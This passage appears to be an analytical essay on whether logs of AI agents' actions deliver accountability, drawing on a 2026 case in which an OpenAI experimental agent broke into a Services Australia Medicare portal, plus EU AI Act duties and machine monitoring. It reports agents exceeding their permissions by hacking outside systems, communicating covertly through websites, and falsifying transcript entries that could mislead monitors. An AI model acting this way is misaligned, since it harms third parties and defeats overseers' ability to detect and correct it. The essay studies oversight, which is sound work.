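The documents contain far more about recording actions than about holding anyone accountable for them. The only clear description of a way to challenge an action came from work on contestable AI in general, not on multi-agent systems.

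These counts are weak evidence of how many products lack such procedures. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that were rich in technical detail, one person did the main coding, and a company may have controls it doesn't publish. Researchers writing about a coding agent also have no particular reason to describe a complaints procedure. Still, the gap is similar in the 17 other documents, of which nine clearly describe traces and one clearly describes a way to challenge an action.

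Shi and DiFranzo's explanation of why a trace can be excellent for a developer and poor for anyone else is more useful than the counts. They argue that traces serve debugging before answerability. A developer who wants to reproduce a failure may need only a list of commands and results. Someone who received a message they should never have seen wants to know who authorised it, under what policy, and who can retract it. They may have no access to the log and no identifier for the action, and may not even know that an agent sent the message.

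Keeping more data doesn't solve this, and a full log may expose passwords, private records and a detailed account of employees' work. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each audience a limited view of the same record, with a shared identifier for each action. An affected person might then see only the action that concerned them, the authority behind it, the responsible organisation and a way to have it corrected. Someone would still have to decide what goes into that view, but the recipient could ask about a specific action.

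### The case for keeping them anyway

Few people doubt that cockpit voice recorders are useful, even though nobody listens to most of what they capture. They exist for the rare flight that has an accident. An unread log of agents' actions could be useful for the same reason.

A stored log can help settle disputes. If a customer complains that an agent cancelled a booking without asking, the company can look up the cancellation and check what the customer had told the agent. The search is short because the complaint identifies the account, the approximate time and the action. A stored log also lets outsiders investigate, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face.

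A stored log may also deter people. Bovens notes that actors often anticipate a forum's criticism and change their behaviour beforehand. In the Netherlands and the UK, inspectors publish detailed reports on individual schools. He found little evidence that many parents act on these reports, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. So a record can put pressure on people even if its intended readers mostly ignore it. But the inspectors had already examined each school and written down what was wrong. A raw log exerts less pressure because people with something to hide know that nobody has found it yet.

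All these benefits depend on somebody noticing the harm. A plane crash is hard to miss, but an agent can do damage without leaving obvious signs. The finance department will eventually look for its deleted archives. If the agent had instead copied them to an outside server, every file would still be in place and nobody would have a reason to open the log.

The arithmetic of deterrence changes accordingly. For a log that people open only after a complaint, a shortcut is a bad bet if

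h × t × L > G,

where h is the chance that the harm comes to light while the log still exists, t is the chance that someone then traces it to the person responsible, and L and G are again the loss and the gain. With h = 0.9 and t = 0.5, the loss has to be a little over twice the gain. If only one harm in ten comes to light, it has to be 20 times the gain.

The person harmed must also be able to tell whose agent was responsible, and some forum must be able to obtain the log. Inside one company, getting the log may take a single email. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation has less control once its agents deal with outsiders, and that on the open internet there may be no authority over both sides. The victim and the company that holds the log may have no contract, shared rules or previous contact.

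### The Medicare portal

All of these difficulties arose in Australia in 2026. In June, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The task called for published statistics, but the model had trouble finding the answer in them. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament, reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

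| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| 16 July | 28 | Hugging Face discloses the attack on its own systems |
| 11 August | 54 | OpenAI discovers the Medicare breach in its records |
| 10 September | 84 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | 85 | Staff at Services Australia see the email |
| 15 September | 89 | Services Australia confirms the weakness and alerts the national cyber agency |
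| About 19 September | 93 | The prime minister's office hears of it |
| 24 September | 98 | The government makes it public |

(It was already the early morning of 19 June in Australia when the breach happened.)

The date of discovery comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), and it fits the tabled documents, which show that OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August. Of the 84 days before the email, 54 passed before OpenAI discovered the incident, and for the other 30 it knew but had not told Services Australia. Reading logs faster would have shortened only the first 54 days. OpenAI sent the email to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day.

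OpenAI found the breach of the Australian government health portal because of the July attack on Hugging Face. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's own statement, explains that after the attack the company began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs to identify other victims. The portal's owner had not noticed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the official investigation to find out why government systems had missed it.

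Defenders of unread logs can point out that OpenAI had detailed records when it needed them. The company could explain in its email that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after 30 days, as Claude Code does by default, this record would have disappeared on 18 July, more than three weeks before anyone looked for it.

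But this case favors those who distrust such logs. No one read the Medicare transcript for almost eight weeks, and OpenAI went looking only because another victim had noticed a different attack.

OpenAI's account changed even after it had read the record. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys. According to IT-Online's summary of the statement OpenAI issued later that month, the model had retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics". The company may simply have kept reading in the meantime. But the difference matters to Services Australia, which needs to know whether to replace its passwords and couldn't have settled the question from the email alone. OpenAI had offered to supply supporting evidence, which is better than a bare summary, but it would still have been choosing what to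 send.

The search has since grown well beyond Australia. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, puts the data under review at 50 petabytes and the cost at more than $500,000 a day. According to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, a person would need 66 million years to read it all without a break. That works out at about 240 words a minute, assuming six characters a word. OpenAI uses AI models to sift the records, working back month by month, and had notified more than 100 organisations by early October. Not every notification means there was a break-in, because OpenAI says it also notifies organisations when it can't tell whether the information was public.

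A company probably wouldn't spend that much on reading old logs unless it had just suffered an international embarrassment. The expense is a fair measure of the gap between keeping every log and knowing what the agents did.

### Recognising what the records show

Somebody may see evidence of a harm without recognising the harm or the need to tell others about it. According to Not For Private Gain's *sept 2026 update* (2026), an OpenAI team noticed as early as May that agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but the company did not understand what this meant. The group campaigns over OpenAI's governance, so it is not a neutral observer. But if its account is right, more reading would not have been enough, because people had already read the relevant records.

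How a company classifies an event can also decide whether outsiders hear about it. OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without permission. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, with a conventional response and public disclosure, but saw the wiki activity as another example of misaligned behaviour it had already documented. A website's owner is unlikely to care which category applies, so companies would do better to decide whom to notify based on who was affected.

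According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, Transluce, the laboratory behind the search tool Docent, found signs of a crude, unsuccessful attack on a US Department of Education website, apparently by agents linked to OpenAI. It also found unwanted activity on other government sites, but couldn't firmly attribute all of it to OpenAI. An outside investigator who starts with the victim can therefore find an incident the developer missed, but may need the developer's logs to establish whose agents were involved.

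### Facing a forum

The Medicare case eventually reached forums of the kind Bovens describes. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, which the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Kwon said "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that OpenAI would support a legal duty to report breaches. The government had set up a task force and was considering new rules.

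So there was an explanation, politicians asked questions, and consequences were possible. It is less clear whether the politicians could test the explanation. Anyone who hears an executive describe what a model did relies on the company's reading of its own records, unless they can get the transcripts and have someone competent to search them.

CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" about the July attack. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over documents. A company may have good reasons to redact, such as keeping attack methods from spreading, but outsiders can't judge those reasons without seeing at least some of what it removed. This is an argument for letting a trusted third party read the original.

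Anthropic also had a long delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* mentions that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The tests went back to April, and the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July, so the earliest took at least three months to become public. That period includes the time Anthropic took to discover the breaches as well as the time it took to announce them. The announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, which may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, though the dates alone don't establish that.

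### What European law requires

A legal duty to keep logs would not have shortened the delays at OpenAI, which had the logs, but a duty to read them might have. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains much more about keeping logs than about reading them. The relevant rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and would not normally cover an agent that moves a database.

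| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it automatically records relevant events throughout its life |
| 14 | Developer | Design it so that people can oversee it in use, understand its limits, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Organisation using the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, monitor the system, and give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it |

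Under Article 12, the recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system after it goes on sale and while it is in use. A company might well have to read some logs to do that monitoring properly. But none of the four articles specifies how much anyone must read, how soon, or what share of errors a reviewer should be able to find. A company could therefore keep every log for six months, appoint a qualified overseer who watches a dashboard, and plausibly claim to have complied.

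Green's criticism applies to Article 14 in particular. The Act requires developers to design for effective oversight and to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine too much. That is more realistic than just putting a person in charge. But overseers who are aware of this tendency can still miss errors, and Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate that they have to reach in a test.

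The Act is stronger on access and consequences. Under Article 21, national authorities can demand the automatic logs from a developer if they give reasons. A breach of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and for a large company the higher limit applies. An official investigator therefore has more power than a journalist or a private victim usually would, but that power is most useful to an authority that already suspects something.

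Some harms come to light slowly, and logs kept only for the legal minimum of six months could easily be gone by then. Six months would have been long enough to preserve the Medicare transcript until OpenAI found it, but not long enough for the wider review. According to The Straits Times, that review goes back to November 2025, and records from that month were more than ten months old by the time of the Sydney hearing.

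These duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act also exempts much research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's experimental model was never intended for release, so it is doubtful that the rules would have covered it.

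### Having machines read every log

If people can't read all the logs and the law doesn't require them to, software could scan everything and alert a person when something looks wrong. OpenAI is moving in this direction and claims, according to IT-Online, that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and paged staff for urgent review. The company has also blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and serves web pages from stored copies. Blocking access is probably better protection than monitoring against this particular harm, because it doesn't depend on anybody recognising a bad action.

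Monitoring would clearly help get the log read sooner. An alert within minutes could have let OpenAI stop the agent, or at least warn Services Australia 84 days sooner. Monitoring also removes the main weakness of an unread log, which is its dependence on a victim's complaint.

It is harder to say whether the monitor would find the wrong action. OpenAI made its claim about Medicare after it knew what had happened, and a detector is much easier to build for a known break-in than for a future one. IT Brief New Zealand describes a somewhat better test, in which OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments where a model had previously misbehaved and reported that its revised controls caught far more of the misaligned actions. These were also known cases, so the result doesn't show how many unfamiliar ones the monitor would miss.

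The number of alerts also affects whether people can review them. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in a million, every billion runs produce 1,000 false alarms, which would take 333 hours to check at 20 minutes each. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, there are 100,000 false alarms, and checking them would take one person about 17 working years, so the alerts would go unread, like the original log.

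The monitor can also share the agent's weaknesses. Shi and DiFranzo don't count a second call to the same model as an independent check. They ask who or what does the checking, what evidence it receives, how that evidence differs from what the agent relied on, and what happens when a check fails. Falsified entries like those in the Hugging Face transcripts could mislead a monitor that reads only the agent's transcript. Comparing transcripts with network records would be a more independent check.

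The response to an alert depends on who receives it. In the sessions IT Brief New Zealand describes, the monitor can pause the model, and the user then reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue. That is reasonable if the danger is to the user's own files. But if the agent is about to enter someone else's server, the decision falls to a user who wants the task finished and won't suffer the damage, and the server's owner may never learn about the decision.

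Machine monitoring therefore reduces how much people have to read, but the developer still judges its own conduct. An outside body could judge that conduct independently without reading every transcript. It could plant test cases to measure what the monitor misses, inspect a random sample of alerts and of runs that raised none, and check that the developer notified the people affected.

The kind of reporting law Kwon supports would need a similar check. If the deadline starts when a company becomes aware of a breach, the company doesn't have to report anything if it never opens its logs. Monitoring makes it harder for the company to claim it didn't know, as long as it can't delete the alerts. Each alert is dated, and a court or a parliamentary committee can ask who received it and what they did next.
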